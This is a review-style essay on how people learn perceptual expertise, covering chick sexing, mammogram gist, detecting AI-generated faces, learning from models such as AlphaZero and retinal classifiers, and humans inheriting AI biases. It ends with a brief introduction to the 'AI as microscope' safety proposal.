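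The evidence that explicit learners transfer at once is weaker. Their advantage for the familiar orientation was not significant in any of the four experiments alone, but it was when Garber and Fiser pooled the explicit learners. A fifth experiment gives better support. After a two-minute break, 36 people who had been told beforehand that the shapes came in pairs scored 72.9 per cent on the familiar orientation and 52.8 per cent on the other.

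Explicit learners also knew the first set of pairs better, scoring 67.9 per cent in the first experiment compared with 55.0 for implicit learners, so they may have transferred more because they knew more. Garber and Fiser responded by selecting implicit learners whose first-phase scores matched those of the explicit learners. These people still showed interference after two minutes and transfer after a 12-hour break with sleep. But the first-phase test had only 24 questions and the implicit group averaged 55 per cent, so many of its high scorers must have been lucky. Lucky scorers would behave like the rest of the implicit group, as these people did, so the comparison does not rule out greater knowledge as the explanation.

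The design also had weaknesses. Garber and Fiser ran the experiments one after another, without randomly assigning people to sleep or stay awake, and did not preregister them. They also found that people's answers about the two orientations were not independent, because the false pairs for one used shapes from real pairs of the other, and people who had rejected a shape once tended to avoid it later. After seeing the data, the researchers corrected for this by counting only the first eight of the 16 questions on the second phase. What remained of this tendency would exaggerate any difference between the two scores, but it does not explain why sleep reversed the direction of the difference.

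The reviewers, whose reports appear with Garber and Fiser's paper, noted that because the survey came last, nobody knows when the explicit learners noticed the pairs. Some may have done so only in the second phase or during the test. Garber and Fiser replied that asking earlier might have made people aware of the pairs, which their fifth experiment shows is easy to do.

The reviewers' other point concerned the forced-choice test, in which people choose the more familiar of two pairs. This choice calls for deliberate thought, which suits people who know that there are pairs. The reviewers argued that a less deliberate measure might have shown implicit learners transferring the structure immediately, and Garber and Fiser accepted that other measures could give different results. If the reviewers are right, the implicit learners may have had the abstract knowledge from the start, and sleep may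 have changed only whether they could use it on the forced-choice test.

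## Expert perceptual judgement, from chick sexing to AI-made faces, 1987–2026

A professional chick sexer looks at about a million birds a year, whereas Garber and Fiser's participants watched only a few hundred scenes of abstract shapes. Egg producers want to get rid of male chicks within hours of hatching, but a rooster's comb takes a month to appear. The sexer therefore turns out the vent under the chick's tail and looks briefly at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that experts often claim to see that a chick is male or female with no idea how they decide.

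### Sexing day-old chicks

In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what the experts were seeing. Irving Biederman had studied a published set of pictures of male and female chicks on and off for almost twenty years without finding the difference, and nearly all the psychologists he asked had failed too. The researchers visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Comparing the circled areas, they saw that male beads bulged outwards and female beads were pointed or flat. They drew the contrast for Carlson, who agreed it separated the sexes.

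To test the rule, they asked 36 students and staff at two universities to sort the 18 pictures, half of them of males. People at one university then spent about a minute reading a page on where to find the bead and how to recognise a male's, which looks round, like a ball or a watermelon. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. People at the other university sorted the pictures twice without the page, and their accuracy fell from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professional sexers scored 72 per cent on the same pictures.

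The professionals' score is low partly because a poultry scientist chose the pictures to illustrate rare and difficult types. If each type were weighted by how often it occurs in real flocks, the professionals would have scored 84 per cent and the instructed novices 90. Professionals can also press on a live chick to make an ambiguous bead easier to read. They reported an average best accuracy at work of 99.4 per cent, at 960 birds an hour, which the novices could not have matched after a minute's reading.

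Before instruction, the pictures that novices found hard were mostly not the ones that professionals found hard (a correlation of 0.21). After instruction, the correlation was 0.82, higher than the 0.57 between two halves of the professional group. This is good evidence that the professionals had been relying on much the same contrast that the novices were taught, and that the researchers had not found a different rule that also worked.

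Experts' failure to explain a skill is therefore weak evidence that nobody can explain it. Some of the sexers could partly explain theirs. They described males as "round" and females as "pointy", and they knew that they were looking at the bead. But none remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live birds and having experts check their work, and by getting to know many "types". One sexer said there were 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than a thousand.

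The page did not cover everything the sexers knew. In some rare types the difference in shape is hard to see, and Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that experts recognise these by their resemblance to examples they have seen before. The sexers said they reached 95 per cent accuracy in two or three months but needed two to six years to reach their best, largely because they saw the rare types so seldom. The researchers suggested that an album of labelled pictures could shorten this period, but did not test the idea. According to the review *Excess Cockerels in the Context of Legal Regulations, Animal Welfare*, vent sexing is still the main technique in commercial layer hatcheries and takes years to master.

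### Half a second with a mammogram

Many radiologists report that they sometimes feel something is wrong when they first see a mammogram, before they have found anything in particular. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an early test of these hunches by Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and their colleagues. Radiologists saw mammograms of both breasts, some with subtle abnormalities, for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. They could tell normal from abnormal better than chance, with a *d*′ of about 0.7 at the shortest duration and about 1 at the longest. Novices did no better than chance.

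*d*′ measures how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, and is zero for someone who is guessing. At a *d*′ of 1, a person shown one normal and one abnormal image will pick the abnormal one about 76 per cent of the time. BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016), from the Boston hospital where Wolfe worked, gives a figure of about 75 per cent after half a second for radiologists with some 20 years' experience.

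When the radiologists had to mark the abnormality on a blank outline of the breast after a half-second view, they did no better than chance. Evans and her colleagues inferred that the hunch comes from a property of the whole image, not from a lucky glimpse of a tumour. By itself, this null result is weak evidence that the radiologists knew nothing about the location, as in other awareness tests. In a later experiment, 14 radiologists marked the right place in 21 per cent of cases in the best condition, and a group that small could easily have had some idea of the location without the result reaching significance.

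Better evidence comes from images with no lesion to find. *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments in which radiologists saw each image for half a second and rated it from 0 to 100. They could still do the task when the two breasts came from different women, so they did not depend on comparing left with right. They could also do it from a single breast, even the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other. Blurring away fine detail greatly reduced their accuracy, but leaving only fine detail made little difference.

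In the last experiment the radiologists saw only patches of tissue, each about an eighth of a breast. When a patch came from a woman with cancer but did not include the tumour, *d*′ was between 0.33 and 0.40. If eight such patches gave independent clues, combining them would multiply *d*′ by the square root of eight, to between 0.9 and 1.1, which is about what radiologists achieve with a whole breast. So a faint difference throughout the tissue would be enough to explain the hunches. Breast density, an obvious candidate for that difference, was almost unrelated to the radiologists' ratings.

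Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, extended the test to scans taken before a cancer was diagnosed. Twenty-three radiologists and breast physicians in Australia saw 200 single-breast mammograms for half a second each. A fifth of the images came from women who had no cancer then or two years later. The table shows, for each of the other kinds of image, how often a radiologist would rate it more suspicious than one of these normal images. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

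| Image | Lowest of the 23 | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast with cancer | 65% | 81% | 92% |
| Earlier scan, with signs that screening had missed | 48% | 65% | 75% |
| Healthy breast, cancer in the other | 48% | 64% | 73% |
| Earlier scan, no visible signs | 45% | 56% | 67% |

The last row is remarkable because the women's cancers were not yet visible, but the median score is only slightly above chance. Twenty of the 23 people scored above 50 per cent, and the result held without the two highest-rated images. People who did well on visible cancers also tended to do well on these scans (correlation 0.59), which suggests they used the same ability for both.

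In Dienes's terms, the radiologists had some judgement knowledge, since they could say that an image looked abnormal, but little structural knowledge of what made it so. Looking for longer does not seem to give them that structural knowledge. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that experts did about as well after half a second as with unlimited time, and that novices were at chance in both conditions.

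Novices can learn to judge mammograms to some extent from labels alone. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023), 15 people without medical training rated mammograms over nine sessions and were told only whether each was normal or abnormal. Afterwards, 12 of the 15 did better on every kind of image, including those without a visible lesion. A week later, most of the improvement on new images seen without feedback had disappeared. The researchers call the learning implicit because nobody told participants which features to use, but they don't claim it was unconscious.

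The history of chick sexing suggests that researchers might eventually identify what the radiologists and the trained novices respond to. A first step is to measure many properties of the images and see which ones correlate with the hunches. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that such measurements can predict the ratings. But a formula with dozens of texture statistics would not tell a trainee where to look. Researchers would still have to turn the measurements into something people can see, as others have tried to do for doctors with the features a neural network detects in retinal images.

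### Learning to spot AI-made faces

AI-generated faces are useful for studying this kind of learning because the experimenter knows which images are fake and the cue is unfamiliar to nearly everyone. Most of the studies use StyleGAN, a family of generators in which one network makes faces while a second is trained to distinguish them from photographs, until the second can barely do so. *AI Hyperrealism*, a 2023 paper by Miller, Steward and colleagues, showed that people judged White AI faces to be human more often than real White faces. The people who made the most mistakes were the most confident.

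A generator of this type tends to produce faces near the average of those it learned from. The generated faces are more symmetrical and better proportioned than real ones, but less distinctive and less memorable. People notice these qualities but misinterpret them, taking familiar-looking faces for real and odd-looking faces for fake.

The obvious way to help people spot AI-made faces is to tell them about the generator's mistakes. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a training session of about five minutes in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. People saw six AI faces with their faults pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then judged ten faces with feedback. The study compared separate groups of trained and untrained people. Of the 664 participants, 283 were super-recognisers, who are exceptionally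 good at recognising faces.

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, directed participants' attention to the whole face. According to their article for general readers, *People can learn to spot AI faces*, 45 people rated about 100 faces on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They learned which faces were AI-made, but nobody told them that AI faces were, for example, more symmetrical. The researchers tested the same people before and after training on faces they had not seen in training.

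Both studies used faces from StyleGAN3, and both included a test in which people had to find the AI face in a small group.

| Study | People | Faces to choose from | Guessing | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Paid online volunteers | 2 | 50% | 42% | 48% |
| Gray and colleagues | Super-recognisers | 2 | 50% | 54% | 64% |
| Dawel and colleagues | Volunteers in the laboratory | 3 | 33% | 40% | 80% |

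The five-minute training brought ordinary people only from below chance to about chance. In another of Gray's experiments, people judged one face at a time. Untrained volunteers identified 31 per cent of the AI faces and trained volunteers 51 per cent, but the trained volunteers' *d*′ was −0.07, so they must have called about half of the real faces fake as well. Training had removed a misleading preference for AI faces without enabling these volunteers to tell AI faces from real ones. Super-recognisers did learn to tell them apart, and their *d*′ rose from about zero to 0.74. They gained about as much as the ordinary volunteers, which led Gray and colleagues to suggest that super-recognisers normally use cues other than rendering faults.

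Dawel's participants all improved, and several were right almost every time. The scores in the table correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.2 before training and 1.6 after. People who simply took the test twice did not improve in this way, so practice with the test cannot explain the gain. A Canadian laboratory repeated the training with similar success, raising accuracy by nearly 30 per cent in under an hour (MacLaurin, 2026, *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*).

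The training study's results contradicted an expectation published four months before. Earlier in the year, Dawel and others had tested 125 people on AI faces, after removing any with obvious flaws, and found that people of ordinary ability did only slightly better than chance. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) concluded from the super-recognisers' small advantage that spotting AI faces was probably not easy to teach.

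The two kinds of training differed in more than the type of cue, so their results don't establish that overall impressions teach better than specific faults. Dawel's participants had about six times as many labelled faces as Gray's and spent up to an hour on them. An experiment that trained ordinary people for an hour on rendering faults, or for five minutes on symmetry, could show how much the type of cue matters. But past attempts to teach faults have had modest results. Gray and colleagues mention one study in which training and feedback raised accuracy by about ten percentage points and another in which three kinds of training made no significant difference.

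Dawel's result also doesn't show that people learned implicitly. A person who rates a face as very symmetrical and then reads that it is AI-made can work out the connection after a few faces and put it into words. The researchers had already named the six qualities, so people only had to learn whether each one suggested a real or an AI-made face and how much weight to give it. Druhan and Mathews's learners had particular trouble passing on weights, and it would be interesting to know whether Dawel's could write instructions that worked for somebody else.

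*Researchers help people detect AI faces* (University of Southampton, September 2026) describes a 15-to-20-minute session in which a team at the university told people directly what the cues meant. The session first corrected how people read cues such as good proportions and familiarity, then added useful cues they overlooked, such as a highly polished image, and finally taught them to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help distinguish real faces from AI-made ones. People also guessed whether faces were real and got feedback, so the training combined stated rules with examples.

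The preprint *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four preregistered experiments with 661 people. Participants did worse than chance at telling real faces from AI-generated ones without training, and better than chance with it. In two of the experiments, people who had taken a shortened version of the training were still above chance 20 days later. Training raised hits and lowered false alarms, so it did more than make people suspicious. Computer models using the same cues reached 94 per cent, better than the trainees, which suggests that people had the right information but did not combine it as well as they could have.

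The Southampton faces came from StyleGAN2, an older generator than the StyleGAN3 used in the other two studies. Cues to particular faults are likely to go out of date first. As Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out, they can vanish with a software update or a different prompt, and a fraudster can discard any image with an obvious fault, such as a third ear. Gray and colleagues expect the benefit of their training to shrink as generators improve. Averageness may last longer as a cue because it comes from the way a generator learns. StyleGAN3 itself dates from 2021, and Dawel and colleagues say they have no evidence yet that their method will work with other generators. They also do not know how long the benefit lasts.

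Training on other kinds of image has begun. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* describes a 30-minute session in which an expert showed US government analysts patterns in 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. The pictures varied in pose and setting, so the lesson did not depend on faces alone. According to the paper, similar training had previously made people better at spotting fake images but no better at recognising real ones.

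### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied the successful intuitions of firefighters and other experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined when intuition can be trusted. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and that the person must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable sign that it is right.

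Chick sexers meet both conditions. Chick anatomy does not change from year to year, experts check trainees' decisions, and sexers can settle a disagreement by cutting the bird open. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correctly sexed bird and charged 35 cents for each error, which required careful records. With such records, a hatchery knows how often a sexer is right and can rely on him without knowing how he decides.

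Radiologists seldom find out whether a vague feeling about a scan was justified, because a cancer that is invisible today may take years to appear. Their first impressions are also unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice after half-second views, and only 13 reached the minimum standard for consistency with themselves. Agreement between radiologists was poor. Raat and colleagues note that skill at these rapid judgements correlates with the number of cases a radiologist reads each year but not with years of experience, as one would expect if the skill fades without regular practice.

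A first impression that is better than chance can still be a bad basis for action when the condition is rare. Evans and colleagues report that about three in a thousand women screened have breast cancer. At a *d*′ of 1, a radiologist who relied only on first impressions, and was as likely to miss a cancer as to suspect a healthy woman, would flag about two of those three women and about 300 of the others. Evans and colleagues say that nobody would propose diagnosing cancer from a glimpse, but suggest that the signal might help in computer aids or in training.

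Everyday experience is a poor way to learn to spot AI-made faces, because people almost never find out whether a profile picture was real, and generators change. It is therefore unsurprising that the most confident people in Miller's experiment made the most errors. Dawel's participants had clear labels and a single generator, and their confidence matched their accuracy only after training. That match holds for the faces they trained on. If they later see faces from a generator that leaves different cues, they may feel just as sure but be wrong much more often, and without labels they would have no way to notice.

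## People who learned from a model, 2018–2026

Dawel's trainees learned to use qualities that researchers had already linked to AI-made faces. Teaching is harder when a model can do something that people cannot and nobody knows how the model does it. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network on about 1.8 million photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to predict risk factors for heart disease. The network also learned to tell men's eyes from women's. Given one photograph of each sex, it would tell which was which 97 per cent of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.97). Ophthalmologists study such photographs throughout their careers without learning to do this.

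Poplin's team mapped the areas that most influenced the network. The maps mainly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but such maps do not show what matters about an area. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, list some of the ophthalmologists' guesses, including the thickness of the nerve head and traces of mascara.

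### Teaching doctors what a network had found

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a network to generate hypotheses. They trained it on far fewer photographs, and it reached an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They then made maps like Poplin's and used a program that alters a photograph until the network responds to it as strongly male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like vessels and a sharper optic disc. From these pictures they listed 14 differences they could measure in real eyes.

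They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, and nine differed in the expected direction. Five of the nine held up in another 400 photographs. Men's retinas had more vessel branches, more branching points and greater total vessel length than women's. Vessels also covered more of the upper quarter nearer the temple, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

All five differences are small. The largest, in the number of branching points, was 0.30 standard deviations in the 400 photographs. Someone who counted the points exactly and used nothing else would pick the man's eye from a pair about 58 per cent of the time. The difference in the number of branches fell from 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs to 0.27 in the next 400. Picking the hypotheses that do best in a small sample exaggerates the differences, so the second check was essential.

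Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. In about 15 minutes of training, both groups saw a presentation that described and illustrated the differences, then practised on 50 pairs of photographs, choosing the man's eye and learning each time whether they were right. Before and after the training, they judged 100 pairs without feedback. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices.

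| | Ophthalmologists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6 | 52.0 |
| Practice with feedback | 74.3 | 80.2 |
| After training | 65.9 | 66.2 |

The ophthalmologists gained 14 points on average, a very large effect (*d* = 2.63) because their scores differed little from one another. Nearly all of them improved, but they were still wrong a third of the time, which is too often for a diagnosis to depend on their judgement. Years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage, which reminded the researchers of Biederman and Shiffrar's novices, who matched professional chick sexers after reading one page.

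The lesson put the differences into words, so people seem to have learned explicitly, but they improved so much that they may also have learned in another way. If the five differences varied independently, a person who measured each one exactly and weighted them perfectly would choose correctly about 65 per cent of the time. The real limit must be lower, because three of the five describe the same network of vessels. Yet ordinary people judging by eye averaged 66 per cent. Either the test photographs showed the differences more clearly than the 400 photographs the researchers had measured, or people picked up something during practice that the presentation had left out. Comparing a group that only read the descriptions with a group that only had feedback would show which is more likely, but everybody in the study had both.

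Since people chose between pairs, their scores are directly comparable with the networks' AUCs. They scored 66 per cent, close to the 66 and 73 of the researchers' own network. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything the network had learned. But equal scores do not show that people and the network used the same features, and Poplin's network would have scored 97, which is 47 points above guessing, compared with about 16 for people. Ipek Oruc, the study's senior researcher, also takes this gap as a sign of differences still to find, according to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health, where she works.

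An earlier attempt to teach the task had done worse. Dieck and colleagues trained a network that classified 82.9 per cent of photographs correctly, then covered small areas of a photograph with grey squares to see which ones changed its answer, which drew their attention to the vessels around the optic disc. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified with confidence, they noticed that the angle between certain veins differed between the sexes. They built an online quiz around this difference, with a tutorial and 50 practice photographs with feedback. The 210 people who finished it then classified 54 per cent of 50 further photographs correctly, and the best scored around 70 per cent. Judging one photograph at a time is harder than choosing between two, but Delavari's participants would still have scored about 61 per cent on a test like this one.

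By 2026 researchers could explain more of the difference, but not all of it. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, used a formula that combines 42 measurements of each photograph, including vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colour at nine places. It scored 80.4 per cent in people over 40, apparently on the same measure on which Poplin's network scored 97. The formula shows that women tend to have a more oval optic disc and vessels that run closer to the centre of vision. The researchers still call the features behind the network's predictions elusive, and no doctor could apply 42 weighted measurements by eye.

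None of these studies trained people with labels alone, as Raat and colleagues did with mammograms. Doing so would test whether people can learn from a network's answers patterns that researchers have not managed to describe.

### Chess ideas without names

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught chess ideas without describing them in words, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and searches through possible continuations. The researchers wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players do not, and to see whether some of the world's best players could learn them.

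When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, *v*, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives *v* · *z*, a measure of how strongly the concept is present. To find *v*, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred in some position and compared it with weaker continuations it had considered. They required the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred one at every step *t*:

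*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(weaker)

If a plan was meant to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many lists of weights can satisfy such conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which sets most weights to zero and keeps only those the comparison requires. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, because such positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.

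Most of the resulting lists were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. They collected positions that exemplified the concept and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

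They then tested novelty by trying to reconstruct each remaining *v* from the network's responses to grandmasters' games and from its responses to AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of candidates survived both filters. Because the novelty test compares games rather than players' knowledge, an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely have a chance to use might pass it.

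The four participants were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first chose a move in every puzzle, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles for each concept. Nobody gave them a name or a rule for any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together. Apart from the difficulty of the material, the procedure resembles an artificial grammar experiment.

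A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The published paper gives the fourth player's final score as 7 out of 15. The table uses 7 out of 16 because that fits both the gain printed in the paper and the 44 per cent given in an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

| Player | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
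| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

If all the puzzles were equally hard and the answers independent, chance would produce a gap this large only a few times in a hundred. Nearly half of the gain came from the player who had solved nothing at first and so could not have done worse. The results by concept are less impressive. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about one time in nine.

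Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Their standard error of 0.12 would put this result far beyond chance, but it is too small to be correct. Whole-number changes with eight rises, two falls and that average must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The study therefore provides real but modest evidence of improvement, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

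Even if the players had certainly improved, it would be unclear what they had learned. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may have taught them to expect strange moves, whatever the concept. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that top players are harder to prime because they always look for unobvious ideas. A control group could have tested for this effect by studying AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles for other concepts and then taking the same final test.

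The student programs did have such a comparison. They learned to solve a concept's puzzles faster when trained on other examples of the concept than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on a concept's examples also made them better at random positions, so some of what they learned was general. The grandmasters, too, may have gained only a better sense of AlphaZero's style, without grasping the individual concepts.

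The grandmasters' comments show that they understood at least some of the solutions. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero reached the same square in two moves, first attacking a knight so that Black would push a pawn to drive the bishop away. The pawn move weakened the cover around Black's king, and in one continuation this allowed White a sound queen sacrifice several moves later. The player called the idea "clever". They had found none of AlphaZero's moves on the first four puzzles for this concept, but found two on the four new ones. Players described other solutions as "something new" or "not natural", and one as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

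The 2023 version also describes a concept that a player failed to learn, which was how to use a space advantage while a pawn behind. The player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, though not all of the plan behind it. In a later puzzle the player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because Black's reply seemed to keep the extra material. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then played something else, which the researchers attributed to overthinking. The players may have learned the idea without learning how far to trust it over the principles they had learned earlier. Druhan and Mathews found the same gap in people who followed someone else's rules for a grammar.

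The researchers did not ask the grandmasters what the puzzles for a concept had in common, so the study cannot show whether what they learned was tacit. The researchers described one concept as using tactical threats against weaknesses to reach long-term and defensive goals, but warned that this description might not capture it. They had taught with examples partly because AlphaZero's ideas might need new words.

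### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from machines for longer and in far greater numbers. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a type of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver of DeepMind, who was there, says in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players thought the operator had made a mistake but now regard the move as reasonable. He also recalls that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the corner sequences people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for sequences of its own. Top players now study the new sequences and use them in competition.

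*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that people's play has improved significantly as a result of AlphaGo's innovations. It also mentions more recent work on opening moves, which found subtler changes that look less alien in light of the game's history.

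Such records don't clearly show what players have learned. A professional can memorise a corner sequence and its refutations without understanding why the program plays it, much as a participant in a grammar experiment can remember letter pairs without learning the grammar. Players also deliberately study the programs' moves and discuss them with one another, so they have probably learned a mixture of memorised moves, stated principles and changed intuitions. Because everyone had access to the new ideas at about the same time, there is no comparison group of similar players without them.

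### A strategy that outlives the machine

Brinkmann and colleagues made the comparison in an experiment with 1,155 people. Participants moved through a network of 12 points, earning or losing points at each of ten moves, and could see only the links from where they stood. Most people avoided losses and took the best move they could see, which could earn 200 points a move, or 2,000 in all. The better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 each, for a total of up to 2,650.

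The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were programs that had trained on 1,000 networks in five minutes, the time people had to try six. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some might be machines but not which. They watched the chosen player's moves on four networks, repeated them, then tried each network and saw how their own solution compared. Players gave no explanations to the next generation.

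None of the 195 people in the first generations found the better strategy. In the 15 populations without machines, one person out of 600 eventually found it, and four others learned it from that person. In the 15 populations that had included machines, 90 per cent of the second generation chose a machine as a teacher, and at least one person in each population's second generation learned the strategy. People in nine of these populations were still using it in the last generation, four steps removed from the machines, but in the other six it died out. The advantage of the populations that had included machines over those without shrank from about 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the last.

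After learning from their chosen player, people wrote down how they approached the task. About 40 per cent of those in the populations with machines mentioned accepting losses on purpose, compared with 2 per cent in the others. One person's advice was to "take a loss for the first three moves". Many of those who did not mention it had not learned the strategy at all, so they were not necessarily tacit learners. The average score in the populations with machines was between 1,800 and 1,900 points, below the 2,000 that a person could earn without the strategy.

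A strategy that fits into one sentence is an easy case, and the researchers made it easy deliberately. They ran ten rounds of pilot studies to find a task whose solution people could learn but would almost never discover. When the solution required exactly three losses, people struggled to learn it in the time they had. In an early pilot, only four out of ten people could reproduce the strategy even after reading it. In the final version, people only had to take every available loss. The experiment therefore shows that a machine's discovery can persist among people who never interacted with the machine, but it gives little evidence of how often real discoveries would be simple enough to spread this way. In the researchers' computer simulation, the benefit lasted only if simulated learners could learn the strategy fairly reliably and chose their teachers by how well they performed. When they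 picked teachers at random, the strategy nearly always disappeared.

### Inheriting a model's mistakes

Choosing the player with the best scores worked because the scores were accurate and the machines had no hidden faults. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested what happens when a system is usually right but wrong in one particular kind of case. In the first of three experiments in their 2023 paper, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 169 psychology students sorted images of imaginary tissue samples, shown as grids of dark and light cells. A sample had a made-up disease if, for example, dark cells outnumbered light ones. All the students practised the rule first, and then half of them saw a recommendation above each image, supposedly from an AI.

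The recommendations were right for 50 of the 60 samples. They were wrong for all ten with a 40 to 60 split between dark and light cells, where the majority was smaller but still visible. None of these appeared among the first ten samples, so students had time to start trusting the system. Students with recommendations misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten samples with this split, and those without misjudged 0.7. The assisted students' scores varied widely, which suggests that some often followed the wrong advice and many hardly ever did. Students who made more of these mistakes also rated the AI as more accurate and helpful.

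In the second experiment, 199 people sorted 60 samples with or without an AI's recommendations, then 25 more without any. Those who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes on their own. They had known the correct rule from the start, so they had not simply lacked information. The AI's errors were also perfectly regular, so people could learn them, whereas random errors at the same rate would have had no pattern to learn.

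The persistent errors have at least two possible explanations. People may have unknowingly shifted the point at which a sample looked mostly dark. Or they may have consciously concluded that samples with a narrow majority were exceptions and that the AI knew better. Only the first would be implicit learning, but both would produce the same errors. Asking people at the end to restate the rule and classify a few samples by that rule alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

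*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI system become more biased themselves. This happened across several kinds of task and AI system, including a widely used image generator. The researchers note that AI judgements tend to be less noisy than human ones. This consistency makes them easier to learn from, whether or not they are right.

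*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that a warning reduced acquired bias. This is encouraging for settings in which somebody already suspects the system, but the paper also describes a case that is harder to guard against. Kwong and colleagues reported that a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria and adopted them. A case study cannot exclude other reasons for the change, but if they are right, the clinicians learned from a model during ordinary work, without a lesson, a list of features or a decision to learn.

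## Whether a concept learned tacitly can be checked for safety, 2019–2026

If Kwong and colleagues are right, their clinicians adopted a model's criteria before anyone asked whether the criteria were sound. One proposal for using powerful AI safely depends on people asking that question first. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described this proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post based on long exchanges with Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied how neural networks work internally.

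Olah suggested building AI systems as microscopes. Developers would train a model only to predict some body of data and never let it act. Researchers would study it with interpretability tools, which are methods for finding out what a network has learned, and people would use the findings to decide what to do. Many researchers instead assume that advanced AI will consist of agents, systems that act in the world to reach a goal. Olah compared the microscope approach with Google Translate, where it would give people access to the knowledge of languages that makes the translations possible, rather than just the translations an ordinary user gets.

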